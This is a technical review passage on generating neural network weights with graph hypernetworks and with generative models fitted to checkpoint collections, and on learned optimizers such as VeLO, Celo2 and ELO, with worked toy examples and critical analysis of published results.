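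The drawback is that each predicted matrix has a rank of at most 32 and, unlike a LoRA adapter, is not added to a full matrix. The predictions need further training, and Zhou and colleagues evaluated them only as a starting point for it. They trained GPT-2 models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the actual next word. GPT-2 Large reached a perplexity of 32.41 when trained from random weights and 24.08 when trained from LoGAH's.

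This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-2 Medium, at less than half the size, reached 22.32 from random weights, so the larger model's run from random weights was a poor baseline. All these runs also used a very low learning rate, 0.000003, which probably favours a model that starts closer to a solution. In the image experiments, the gain over random weights was large on CIFAR-100 (63.5% against 57.0% for an 86-million-weight vision transformer) but nearly zero on ImageNet (63.7% against 63.6%). Orthogonal initialization, a standard random method that needs no training, reached 63.9% on ImageNet. LoGAH shows that a tiny hypernetwork can produce weights for a network of 774 million weights, but not that those weights save much training at that size.

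### What the predictions contain

A graph hypernetwork learns to predict weights for one dataset. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate LoGAH for each task. Weights predicted for one dataset can help on a similar one, but a hypernetwork trained on CIFAR-100 gave little benefit on ImageNet. They also expect that the hypernetwork would need retraining for an architecture very different from those in training.

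GHN-3 also adapts its weights to each architecture less than one might expect. Knyazev and colleagues compared predicted weight blocks of the same shape across the 74 PyTorch networks, using cosine distance (0 for blocks pointing in the same direction). For one common convolution shape, the average distance was 0.31 with GHN-3 and 0.92 in normally trained networks, even after aligning their units. For 1,024 by 1,024 blocks it was 0.095 against 0.895, and the first layers GHN-3 predicted were nearly identical across the networks. The SHINE adapters were similar in this respect, since they were mostly the same for every passage. GHN-3 has plausibly learned a serviceable general set of ImageNet weights, which it adjusts to the architecture. The adjustment does matter. When Knyazev and colleagues removed message passing from GHN-2, so that each node's weights depended only on its own type and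 shape, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 42.2%. But neither version provides an explanation of what a predicted filter does in the finished network.

### Since 2024

Progress on predicting weights for unseen architectures has slowed. Nothing from 2025 or 2026 appears to have gone beyond LoGAH's 774 million weights, and the direct follow-ups are narrower. In *Starting Positions Matter*, Yun and Wong (2025) adapted graph hypernetworks to networks that store weights in very few bits. They improved accuracy considerably at 4 bits and got above chance at 2, but still describe predicted weights as significantly less accurate than trained ones. *HyperNAS* (2025) returns to the 2018 goal of architecture search and uses a hypernetwork only as an extra training task for a model that ranks architectures.

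*Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (Zhou, 2026), the most direct successor to graph hypernetworks, does not use a graph. Its generator outputs one weight at a time from a list of numbers describing the weight's position, the target network's layers and the task, so it can stay the same size (about 660,000 weights) however large the target is. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers of mixed depth and width, it scored 90.4% on both seen and unseen architectures, close to ordinary training for networks of this kind. However, the architectures were all variations on one design, with at most about 1.4 million weights. In a test on networks that differed only in depth, accuracy was 88.4% on seen architectures and 84.3% on 20 unseen ones. Most of that gap came from a single network deeper than any in training, whose accuracy must have been close to chance if it accounted for the whole gap.

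Newer generators learn from trained checkpoints, which graph hypernetworks were designed not to need. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) trained on 100,000 small finished networks that averaged 83.2% accuracy. Its generated networks averaged 82.4% when every hidden layer was 1.5 times as wide as in training, and 79.0% at half the width. *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (2026) matched the accuracy of the trained originals for 19 image-classifier architectures of up to 27 million weights. GHN-2 never came close to matching trained networks, but all 19 architectures were in the newer generator's training set.

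## Generating weights by learning from collections of trained networks

To generate weights by learning from trained networks, a researcher collects many networks that already work, fits a generative model to their weights, much as an image generator is fitted to pictures, and samples new weights from it. The fitting usually doesn't involve running the collected networks. A hypernetwork, by contrast, learns from its target network's loss on a task, without needing any trained networks. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Modeling of Weights* that a hypernetwork typically gives one fixed set of weights for one input, while a generative model can produce many different networks for the same task.

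### From checkpoints to new weights

These methods start by collecting checkpoints, and the collections vary widely in size and in how many training runs they come from. G.pt (2022) was trained on millions of checkpoints from tens of thousands of runs. p-diff (2024) used 300 checkpoints from a single run. DeepWeightFlow (2026) typically uses 100 networks per task, each from the end of a separate run.

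Symmetry also causes problems because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. A generator that blends two XOR networks differing only in the order of their hidden units may output a useless network halfway between them. Developers can align the networks first, add randomly reordered copies to the training set, or make the generator equivariant to reordering.

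The weights then need compressing or splitting, because most generative models can't handle so many as one list. Even ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11 million. One method cuts the list into short pieces, called tokens. Another uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns the weights into a short code (the latent code) and a decoder turns the code back into weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler method that finds the directions in weight space along which the collection varies most and describes each network by its coordinates along them.

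Small compression errors can greatly change a network's output. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces eight of the nine XOR weights perfectly but returns −1.6 instead of −2 for the other. The mean squared error is only about 0.02, but the output for (1, 1) is now 0.4 instead of 0. On The TWIML AI Podcast's *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026), Borth, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, recalls that his group's early autoencoder had a very low error, yet the reconstructed networks hardly worked. He compares them to the blurry pictures of early image generators.

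The fourth step is the generative model. The simplest kind, kernel density estimation, places a small probability distribution around each known code and draws new codes from these distributions. Diffusion is more flexible. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real example, and a network learns to predict that noise. To sample, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, until the result resembles the training examples. Latent diffusion applies this process to the compressed codes.

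Flow matching has the same goal but learns a direction of travel. For a random starting point x₀ and a training example x₁, it defines

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

for t between 0 and 1. The velocity along this line is x₁ − x₀, and a network v learns to minimize the average of ‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖². Take the XOR weight of −2 and a random start of 0.5. The velocity is −2.5, and at t = 0.4 the point is at −0.5. The network's only inputs are the −0.5 and the 0.4, and lines from many other pairs pass through the same point, so it learns the average velocity there. To generate weights, the program draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1.

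Finally, the program decodes the sample into weights, loads them into the architecture and measures the network's performance. Some samples need repair first. For instance, batch normalization layers store running averages of the data that passed through them in training, and a weight generator doesn't reproduce these averages reliably.

### p-diff and recurrent diffusion

Kai Wang and colleagues introduced p-diff in 2024. They trained an image classifier until it converged, continued for one more epoch, saved 300 checkpoints at consecutive steps, and fitted a latent diffusion model to them. In their main analysis, p-diff generated only the last two batch normalization layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, roughly 2,000 of its 11 million weights. When Zeng and colleagues reran the method, the generated networks were slightly more accurate than the checkpoints they came from.

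Kai Wang's group followed up in 2025 with recurrent diffusion, which generates complete networks. It splits the weights into tokens and models how they depend on each other with a recurrent network, whose output guides a diffusion model. However, *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta and Biggs, 2026) reports that recurrent diffusion can take hours to produce a set of networks comparable to those its own method generates in a second or two each.

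### Do the samples differ from the training checkpoints?

A generator can achieve high accuracy by copying a good checkpoint, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it has learned anything general. Zeng and colleagues tested whether p-diff, G.pt, HyperDiffusion and the generative version of Hyper-Representations copy checkpoints. HyperDiffusion generates small networks that each store one 3D shape, such as an airplane. The generative version of Hyper-Representations adds kernel density estimation to the autoencoder described earlier.

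They measured the distance in weight space from each generated network to the nearest training checkpoint, and compared it with the distance from each training checkpoint to its own nearest neighbour:

| Method | Training checkpoint to its nearest neighbour | Generated network to nearest training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |
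| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

With the first three methods, a generated network is closer to some training checkpoint than separately trained networks are to each other. The Hyper-Representations autoencoder damages the weights, so its generated networks are compared with reconstructed checkpoints. In the p-diff row, generated networks are farther from the nearest checkpoint than the checkpoints are from each other, but only because the checkpoints come from consecutive steps of one run. Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks of the same kind from different random starts, and the average distance from each to its nearest neighbour was about 44. So p-diff's samples all come from a tiny region of weight space.

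Networks with similar weights can behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared the networks' mistakes. Their similarity score for two classifiers is the number of test images both get wrong, divided by the number at least one gets wrong. If one fails on images 3, 8 and 15 and the other on 8, 15 and 20, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A generated network counts as novel if its highest score against any training checkpoint is low.

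A network can be novel simply because it performs badly, so a fair test compares generated networks with equally novel ones made by a simple method. Zeng and colleagues did this by adding random noise to training checkpoints until they matched the novelty of the generated networks. The noisy checkpoints were often at least as accurate as the networks from G.pt and Hyper-Representations. For HyperDiffusion, the quality of the shapes did not differ significantly. This is the most convincing of the tests because it doesn't require deciding how similar a generated network must be to a training checkpoint to count as a copy.

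p-diff did beat the noise. But its weights cluster around the average of the training weights, and averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model is a known way to gain some accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues simply averaged 16 random checkpoints, the result closely matched p-diff in both accuracy and novelty.

It isn't clear why the generators copy. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, since Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary image diffusion model on 2,749 flower photographs, the same as the number of networks HyperDiffusion learned from, and it produced new flowers. Capacity may play a part, as each generator had about 5 to 31 times as many parameters as there were numbers in its training set. But shrinking the generators, training them for less time or adding regularization, all standard guards against memorization, didn't make the samples much more novel without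 also making them worse. Adding a single random reordering of the networks to the training set made HyperDiffusion stop producing recognizable shapes.

### DeepWeightFlow

Zeng and colleagues say that other methods may memorize less, and later work avoids some of the weaknesses they found. DeepWeightFlow, which Gupta and Biggs led, learns from separate training runs because checkpoints from one run can make the collection artificially uniform. It aligns the networks, compresses large ones with PCA, and trains a simple flow matching model on the result. The generated networks need no further training:

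| Target network | Training networks | Generated, aligned first | Generated, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 96.32% | 96.17% | 96.19% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.55% | 93.47% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 83.30% | 83.07% | 82.58% |

The largest generated network was BERT-Base, a language model with 118 million weights that predicts the ratings of Yelp reviews. The correlation between predicted and true ratings was 0.7909 for the generated networks and 0.7902 for the training networks. The ResNet-18 figures depend on recomputing the batch normalization averages from a small set of images. Without this step, the generated networks' accuracy was close to chance.

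Gupta and Biggs report that the generated networks make different mistakes from the training networks and are distinct from training networks with a little noise added. This partly answers the objection, but being distinct from noisy copies is a weaker result than being more accurate than noisy copies at equal novelty. Three of the four earlier methods failed the accuracy comparison.

For a collection of 100 networks, PCA keeps 99 directions, so the flow model for BERT-Base generates 99 numbers, which PCA turns into 118 million weights. The model can therefore output new weighted sums of the 100 training networks, including sums with negative coefficients, but nothing else. Mixing networks from different random starts usually ruins them, so an unaligned mixture that reaches 93.47% is probably dominated by a single training network.

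The equivariant flow matching model mentioned at the end of the previous section provides better evidence against plain copying. It generated working networks 1.5 times as wide as any in its training set, so they can't simply be stored checkpoints.

Training DeepWeightFlow's flow model takes about 3 minutes for ResNet-18 on one GPU, and sampling a BERT-Base takes 22 seconds, but someone first has to train 100 networks for that architecture and task. The generated networks could be useful for ensembles, where several networks vote and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. They don't seem to be better than the networks used to train the flow model. After five epochs of fine-tuning on STL-10, a different image dataset, generated ResNet-18s reached 84.63% accuracy and the original training networks 84.61%. Gupta and Biggs also tried training one model on several architectures or datasets,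 but the networks it generated were not competitive.

### GeoSANE

Borth raises the same problem about his own group's early work, asking what is gained if a generator needs 1,000 purpose-trained networks to produce the next one. His answer is to learn from networks that other people have already trained and published. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) did this for general image models, and *GeoSANE* (Hanna, Falk and colleagues, 2026) did it for models that interpret satellite and aerial data.

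They searched the public repository Hugging Face by keyword and kept 103 models with about 38 billion weights in total. The search was imprecise, and one of the models appears to generate minimaps for the game Counter-Strike. They cut the weights into 165 million tokens of 230 numbers, each tagged with its layer and position, and trained an autoencoder with about 900 million parameters to reconstruct them. The autoencoder had already been trained on a larger set of general vision models.

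GeoSANE uses kernel density estimation instead of diffusion. It encodes an existing network, for example a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, draws new codes from the region around that network's code, and decodes them into weights for the same architecture. Hanna and colleagues generated ten candidates, kept the best three and fine-tuned each on the actual task for 50 epochs. The scores below are for five of their ten datasets, on the usual 0 to 100 measure for each:

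| Dataset | Trained from random weights | Fine-tuned ImageNet network | Generated, general vision models only | Generated, with satellite models | Best published satellite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| fMoW | 35.7 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| BigEarthNet | 69.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| DFC2020 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| DIOR | 67.5 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 |

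The two middle columns are the most informative. When the autoencoder had learned only from general vision models, its networks were barely better than the ImageNet network they started from. Adding the satellite models gave gains of up to 6 points. So the autoencoder learned something useful about satellite data from weights alone and transferred it into a network that lacked it. Adding noise to a checkpoint would not be expected to give gains this large. However, Hanna and colleagues didn't run the novelty tests, and some of the strongest published models they compare against, including CROMA, DOFA and Scale-MAE, are in the training collection. GeoSANE beat the best published model on five of the ten datasets and fell short on the other five.

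GeoSANE can also generate small networks. On BigEarthNet, a generated ResNet-18 scored 83.7, while the best one made by distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) scored 67.3. Distillation did better for an even smaller network on fMoW, scoring 25.5 to GeoSANE's 17.7.

### 350 GPU-hours against 12,000

On the podcast, Borth says that GeoSANE equals or beats a recent satellite model that took 12,000 GPU-hours to train, and that his group used 350. That would be about 34 times fewer. The 12,000 figure comes from *TerraFM* (2025), which describes a model with 300 million weights that trained on satellite data for 200 epochs on 64 GPUs. Hanna and colleagues don't give total GPU-hours for GeoSANE, but say they trained it for 150 epochs on a single H100 GPU. Since 350 hours is about two weeks on one GPU, Borth's figure probably covers that run. He doesn't say whether it includes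 the earlier training on general vision models or the fine-tuning that every generated network needs.

The comparison is between building a weight generator (GeoSANE) and training a different model from raw data (TerraFM). Their results were comparable in the one test that included both, which covered four standard classification tasks. GeoSANE scored higher on two (74.2 to 73.1 and 65.7 to 64.9) and TerraFM on the other two (98.6 to 97.7 and 99.0 to 98.6).

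The saving depends heavily on which model GeoSANE is compared with. *RAMEN* (2025), another model for Earth observation, took about 800 GPU-hours, so using it as the comparison would cut the factor from 34 to about 2. GeoSANE's 350 GPU-hours also exclude the compute used for the 103 models in its collection. That is reasonable if those models would exist anyway, but GeoSANE reuses their compute-intensive training and doesn't replace it.

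Borth acknowledges two further limits. The generated weights are still somewhat blurry, so they need fine-tuning. The method also has to start from a well-trained network, so it is useful only when the target domain differs from that network's. His group is working on a version that would start from a summary of a dataset instead. For now, the decoder can also reconstruct only architectures that were in its collection, whereas a graph hypernetwork can at least be applied to new ones.

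### Weights as a kind of data

Zhangyang Wang, Peihao Wang and Kai Wang make the broadest case for this approach in *Position* (2026). They argue that checkpoints are a type of data in the same sense as images and text, and that sampling from a learned distribution of models should become a standard tool. Developers would then consider which distribution to sample from before considering how to fine-tune a model. They consider weight generation already practical for small add-ons such as LoRA adapters, for mid-sized models and for learning on a user's device, but say it doesn't solve every problem of training or scale.

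The main scientific premise of these methods is that good networks occupy low-dimensional, highly structured regions of weight space. Zeng and colleagues' measurements partly support this. They estimated that around 100 independent variables describe a collection of small CIFAR-10 classifiers, far fewer than the number of weights. But the same method gave about 24 for the CIFAR-10 images, and the estimate was also higher for weights than for images on the other three datasets. Weights do have structure to learn, but it appears to be harder to learn than the structure of images. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether this explains the copying.

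The largest network with fully generated weights in these experiments has hundreds of millions of weights, and Gupta and Biggs name a billion as their next target. Collections of larger networks are also harder to assemble. Training 100 separate copies of a small classifier takes little compute, but nobody trains 100 copies of a frontier-scale model, and published checkpoints of that size are few and differ in architecture.

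## How a learned optimizer computes updates and is trained

Generated weights often need ordinary training afterwards. A learned optimizer changes that training by replacing the formula for weight updates with a small network. The newest learned optimizers still reuse large parts of two hand-designed formulas, Adam and Muon.

### Adam

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam does three things at every step:

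- m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g
- v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²
- w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + 0.00000001)

m (known as momentum) and v are Adam's two running averages, and η is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂.

When the XOR network's −2 weight is set to −1, the slope is 2. At the first step m̂ and √v̂ are both 2, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to −1.1. A slope of 200 would have moved it by the same amount. At the second step the slope is 1.8, m̂ is 1.89 and √v̂ is 1.90, so the weight again moves by almost exactly 0.1. Adam takes smaller steps when a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, because m̂ is then small compared with √v̂. AdamW, a common variant, also pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay).

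### Muon

Adam treats each weight separately, while Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at once. Suppose the momentum for a 2 by 2 matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives (2, 1.9), but multiplying it by (1, −1) gives only (0, 0.1). An update in this direction would change the layer's response to the first input about 28 times as much as its response to the second. Adam's first step would turn all four entries into 1, so the response to (1, −1) would not change.

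Muon's update has the rows (0.05, 1.00) and (1.00, −0.05). It changes the response to (1, 1) by (1.05, 0.95) and the response to (1, −1) by (−0.95, 1.05). The two changes are equally large.

Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, which splits it into pairs of one input pattern and one output pattern, each pair with a strength called a singular value. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon as keeping the patterns and setting every nonzero singular value to one, so the update is UVᵀ. This step, called orthogonalization, gives patterns that are weak in the gradient as much influence as the dominant ones.

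Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Muon first scales the matrix down, and each round then replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. In the example, five rounds turn the singular values 1.95 and 0.05 into 0.70 and 1.01, which are close enough to equal.

PyTorch's documentation recommends Muon only for the weight matrices of hidden layers, and a standard method such as AdamW for biases and embeddings. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Muon is becoming the preferred optimizer for large language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

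### A small network in place of the formula

A learned optimizer takes similar quantities as inputs, but training determines how it combines them. Here is a toy version with two hidden units. Its inputs are a weight's gradient g, its momentum m and the recent size of its gradients, s:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.5·g + 0.5·m − 0.2·s)
- u₂ = ReLU(m − g)
- update = −0.1 × (0.6·u₁ − 2·u₂)

At Adam's second step on the XOR weight, these inputs were about g = 1.8, m = 1.9 and s = 1.9. The hidden units give 1.47 and 0.1, so the update is −0.1 × (0.88 − 0.2) = −0.068, and the weight moves from −1.1 to −1.168. Adam would have moved it to −1.2. The second unit slows training down when the gradient falls below its recent average. That is a poor idea here, because the weight still has a long way to go to −2. Meta-training would adjust the numbers in the three formulas. (A practical version also needs more units,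 since this one never moves a weight whose gradient and momentum are both negative and equal.)

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) lists the 39 inputs of a standard design, including the weight, its gradient, momentum over three time spans, the average squared gradient of the weight's row and column, and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units turns these inputs into a direction d and a magnitude m′, and the weight changes by −0.001·d·exp(0.001·m′).

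The same network, with about 2,400 weights, computes the update for every weight in the target, so it can train a target of any size. It also respects the reordering symmetry without special layers, since swapping two hidden units swaps their gradients and hence their updates. But none of the 39 inputs describes what the weight does in the target network. Two weights with the same inputs get the same update, even if one helps detect a pair of ones and the other does something unrelated.

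### Inner loop and outer loop

Meta-training finds good values for the small network's own weights, φ. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a training task, such as classifying small images, and random starting weights θ₀ for the target.
2. Train the target for T steps with the current optimizer. This is the inner loop.
3. Compute the meta-loss, for example the target's average loss over those steps.
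4. Change φ so that the meta-loss goes down. This is the outer loop, and it usually relies on a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam.

The outer loop minimizes (1/T) Σₜ L(θₜ), averaged over many tasks. Each θₜ depends on the learned optimizer's parameters φ because the learned optimizer produced it.

The simplest learned optimizer has a single learned number, c, and changes each weight by −c·g. On the XOR weight, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2c. With c = 0.1, the loss after ten steps is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The outer loop adjusts c based on how a slight change in c would affect this final loss.

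### Differentiating through a long run

In principle, backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to the optimizer's parameters φ by treating the whole training run as one very deep network. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) list three difficulties in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*: memory use grows with the length of the run because backpropagation must store the intermediate states, φ changes only once per run, and the gradients can become useless.

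The one-number optimizer shows why. We leave out the output unit's ReLU here because it would hide any overshoot. After 100 steps the loss is (1 − 2c)²⁰⁰. At c = 0.9 that is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and at c = 1.1 it is about 7 × 10¹⁵, with a slope of about 2 × 10¹⁸. An outer step based on this slope would move c far from any sensible value. When φ contains thousands of numbers, the meta-loss can have many such cliffs close together.

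One remedy is to split the run into short segments and backpropagate through one at a time. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used segments of 20 steps in runs of 100. But short segments favour updates that lower the loss soon, even if they make later progress harder. Vicol and colleagues tested a small artificial problem in which short segments give a gradient with the wrong sign. Backpropagation through segments of 1 or 10 steps failed to converge, while segments of 100 steps moved the parameter in the right direction.

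### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid backpropagating through the run. They try slightly different versions of φ and compare the results. For one random change ε, drawn with standard deviation σ, the estimate of the outer gradient is

ε · (L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)) / 2σ²

and the final estimate averages this over many random changes. In the one-number example, take c = 0.1 and ε = σ = 0.02. Ten steps with c = 0.12 end at a loss of 0.0041, and ten steps with c = 0.08 end at 0.0306. The estimated slope is −0.66, close to the exact value of −0.58, so the outer loop should raise c.

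Each copy of the run needs to store only its current state, and separate machines can run the copies in parallel. Averaging over nearby versions of φ also smooths out the cliffs. However, the estimates are noisy, and the noise tends to grow with the number of weights in φ. Each estimate is also slow to compute from full-length runs, and applying ES to short segments brings back the bias toward quick gains.

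Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), the method that Vicol and colleagues introduced, uses short segments without this bias. It makes two changes to ES:

- Each copy continues from the state where its own previous segment ended. In ordinary ES on segments, all copies start each segment from the same state.
- PES multiplies the loss in each segment by the sum of all random changes that the copy has had so far, ξₜ = ε₁ + … + εₜ, instead of only the latest one.

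The sum is needed because the changes in the first two segments also affect the loss in the third, through the weights. PES is therefore an unbiased estimator of the smoothed outer gradient for a fixed φ. In practice, training updates φ between segments, so the state always comes partly from older versions of φ. Vicol and colleagues say small outer steps can mitigate this.

Persistent evolution strategies (PES) reached a lower meta-loss than ordinary evolution strategies (ES) when each was used to meta-train a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps, split into segments of only 4 steps. Its results also varied less between starting points. PES makes meta-training on longer runs much more practical, but this experiment doesn't show that the resulting optimizer works on other networks.

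### From one LSTM to VeLO

Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at each step, with two layers of 20 units. All the target network's weights shared the same LSTM, but each weight had its own memory, so the LSTM could learn its own version of momentum instead of receiving it as an input. They needed separate LSTMs for the convolutional and fully connected layers of an image classifier. An optimizer trained on a network with smooth activation functions did not generalize to one with ReLU units.

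A single tiny rule is probably too limited for all kinds of networks, but a bigger one would have to run for every weight at every step. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, solved this with a hypernetwork. VeLO has two levels:

- **One LSTM run per tensor.** (A tensor is one weight matrix or one list of biases.) The LSTM has 512 units. Its inputs are summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the fraction of training that remains, and whether the loss is falling or rising. The tensors also exchange information, by taking the maximum of their features.
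- **One tiny network per weight.** It has two layers of 4 units and computes the weight's update. The LSTM chooses its weights for each tensor, as a weighted sum of a learned bank of such networks. This is the same idea as the banks of stored adapters.

The LSTM also outputs a step size for each tensor. Making the LSTM larger adds little computation when the target network is large, because the number of tensors grows much more slowly than the number of weights.

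Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO with ES on full-length runs, on a very wide range of small tasks, including training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. The meta-loss was the loss at the end of the run, so VeLO can let the loss stall or even rise midway if this leads to a lower final loss. For this, it must be given the number of training steps in advance, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat.

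### Celo2

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, went in the opposite direction and reduced what the optimizer has to learn. For each weight matrix, Celo2 does the following:

1. It computes features for every weight, much like the 39 above but without the step count, and normalizes them.
2. A network with two layers of 8 units turns each weight's features into one number. Together these numbers form a raw update matrix.
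3. Newton–Schulz orthogonalizes this matrix, exactly as in Muon.
4. Celo2 rescales the result to a standard size, multiplies it by a learning rate that the user chooses, and applies weight decay.

In the language-model tests, AdamW updates the embeddings and biases. One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of its small network instead of the momentum.

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 with PES on four tasks, all of them classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They also multiplied each target's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the rule could not rely on weights of a particular size. They then tested variations on a language model with 30 million weights. These tests used a version without orthogonalization:

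| Version | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| No random scaling in meta-training | 4.417 |
| Output not rescaled to a standard size | 3.961 |
| 4 units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 units per layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |

Human choices about scaling made a large difference, but a bigger learned network did not help. Moudgil and colleagues chose these settings on a language model, so the result partly reflects evidence from language modelling, even though the learned weights come only from tiny image tasks.

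The version without Muon's orthogonalization step also trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 stably, so the learned part can work without it. Adding the step and using AdamW for the biases improved the results.

### ELO

Huang and colleagues changed the meta-training instead of the optimizer. They argue that always starting the inner loop from random weights wastes compute, because the optimizer soon handles the early steps well and tends to fail later, when small errors have accumulated. Their method, Efficient Long-Horizon Learning (ELO), has two parts.

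The first is a resume buffer. After each run, ELO saves the target's state at the step with the lowest loss. The next run starts from this state with a probability of 80%, and otherwise from random weights. The longest chain of runs reached step 5,153 when this probability was 10%, and step 91,221 when it was 90%. Huang and colleagues chose 80% because it worked well for training a 124-million-weight GPT-2. They later report results on the same model, so that test is not fully independent.

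Starting from hard points too early made meta-training unstable, which is why the second part is imitation of a hand-designed optimizer, the expert. A number α rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. The target's next weights are (1 − α) times those the expert would produce plus α times those from the learned optimizer. Halfway through, the XOR weight above would move by about −0.084, the average of Adam's −0.1 and the toy rule's −0.068. The meta-loss shifts in the same way:

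(1 − α) · (0.7 · direction error + 0.3 · size error) + α · task loss

The direction error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the learned optimizer's update and the expert's, and the size error is the difference between their lengths. By the end of training, the loss includes only the task loss, so the learned optimizer can make updates that differ from the expert's.

Adam was the best expert for the standard design that updates each weight separately, while Muon was the best for Celo2. Huang and colleagues suggest that a rule for single weights can't easily imitate Muon's orthogonalization, which needs the whole matrix. Celo2 already has orthogonalization built in, so imitating Muon mainly means learning to output something like momentum.

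### Learned and hand-made parts

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) restricts the learned part in another way. Its optimizer stores six averages of past gradients, covering the latest gradient, the 2 before it, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. A network with 37,389 weights outputs one coefficient for each average, and up to 256 of the target's weights share the same six coefficients. The coefficients can't be negative, so every update is a weighted sum of past gradients with the sign reversed, and the network sets only how much each period counts and how large the step is.

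| Optimizer | What it learns | What people designed or set |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM optimizer (2016) | How a weight's gradient history becomes an update | Scaling of inputs and outputs |
| VeLO | Update rule for each tensor, step sizes and their schedule | Input features and the length of the run |
| Celo2 | How a weight's features become a raw update | Features, normalization, orthogonalization, step size and schedule |
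| ELO version of Celo2 | The same, after first imitating Muon | The same, plus the choice of Muon as expert |
| Choi and colleagues | Coefficients for past gradients | The averages and the form of the update |

Since VeLO, these designs have given people more control over the form of the update, but they all still use backpropagation to compute the gradient, which contains most of the information about the target.

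### Weight nowcasting and Lion

Weight nowcasting is a related method that predicts future weights instead of computing each training step. In the XOR example, plain gradient descent moves the weight from −1 to −1.2 and then −1.36. Each move is 0.8 times the previous one, so these three values are enough to predict that the weight will end at −2, without computing another gradient. Real weights don't follow such a simple pattern, so a nowcasting network learns from earlier training runs how weights tend to change. NiNo, which Boris Knyazev and four co-authors published in 2025, uses a graph neural network, so it can also use information about the connected units when predicting a weight. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam trains the target for a while, then NiNo replaces the weights with its prediction of their future values, and Adam continues from there.

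Lion, which researchers at Google published in 2023, came from an automated search over short programs, and it contains no neural network. At each step it mixes the momentum with a little of the current gradient and keeps only the sign of the result:

w ← w − η · (sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g) + λ·w)

Here λ sets the weight decay, and Lion then updates m. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves up or down by η. Although an automatic search found Lion, people can read the rule, predict its behaviour on a given gradient and analyse why it works. They can also calculate any single update of a learned optimizer from the small network's weights, but they have no comparably short description of its rule.

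## Learned optimizers against hand-designed optimizers

Meta-training a learned optimizer takes compute, and its update rule is much harder to read than Lion's or Adam's. The case for using one therefore depends on whether it trains networks better than a hand-designed formula. This is hard to measure because the ranking of two optimizers can change with how they are compared.

### What a fair comparison needs

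Which of two optimizers does better can depend on whether they are given equal data or equal time, as a comparison of two hand-designed optimizers, Muon and AdamW, shows. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two language models and two vision transformers with each optimizer, starting each pair of runs from the same weights. Muon won every comparison when both had the same amount of data, but when both had the same amount of time, Muon led on images and AdamW led on language. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time.

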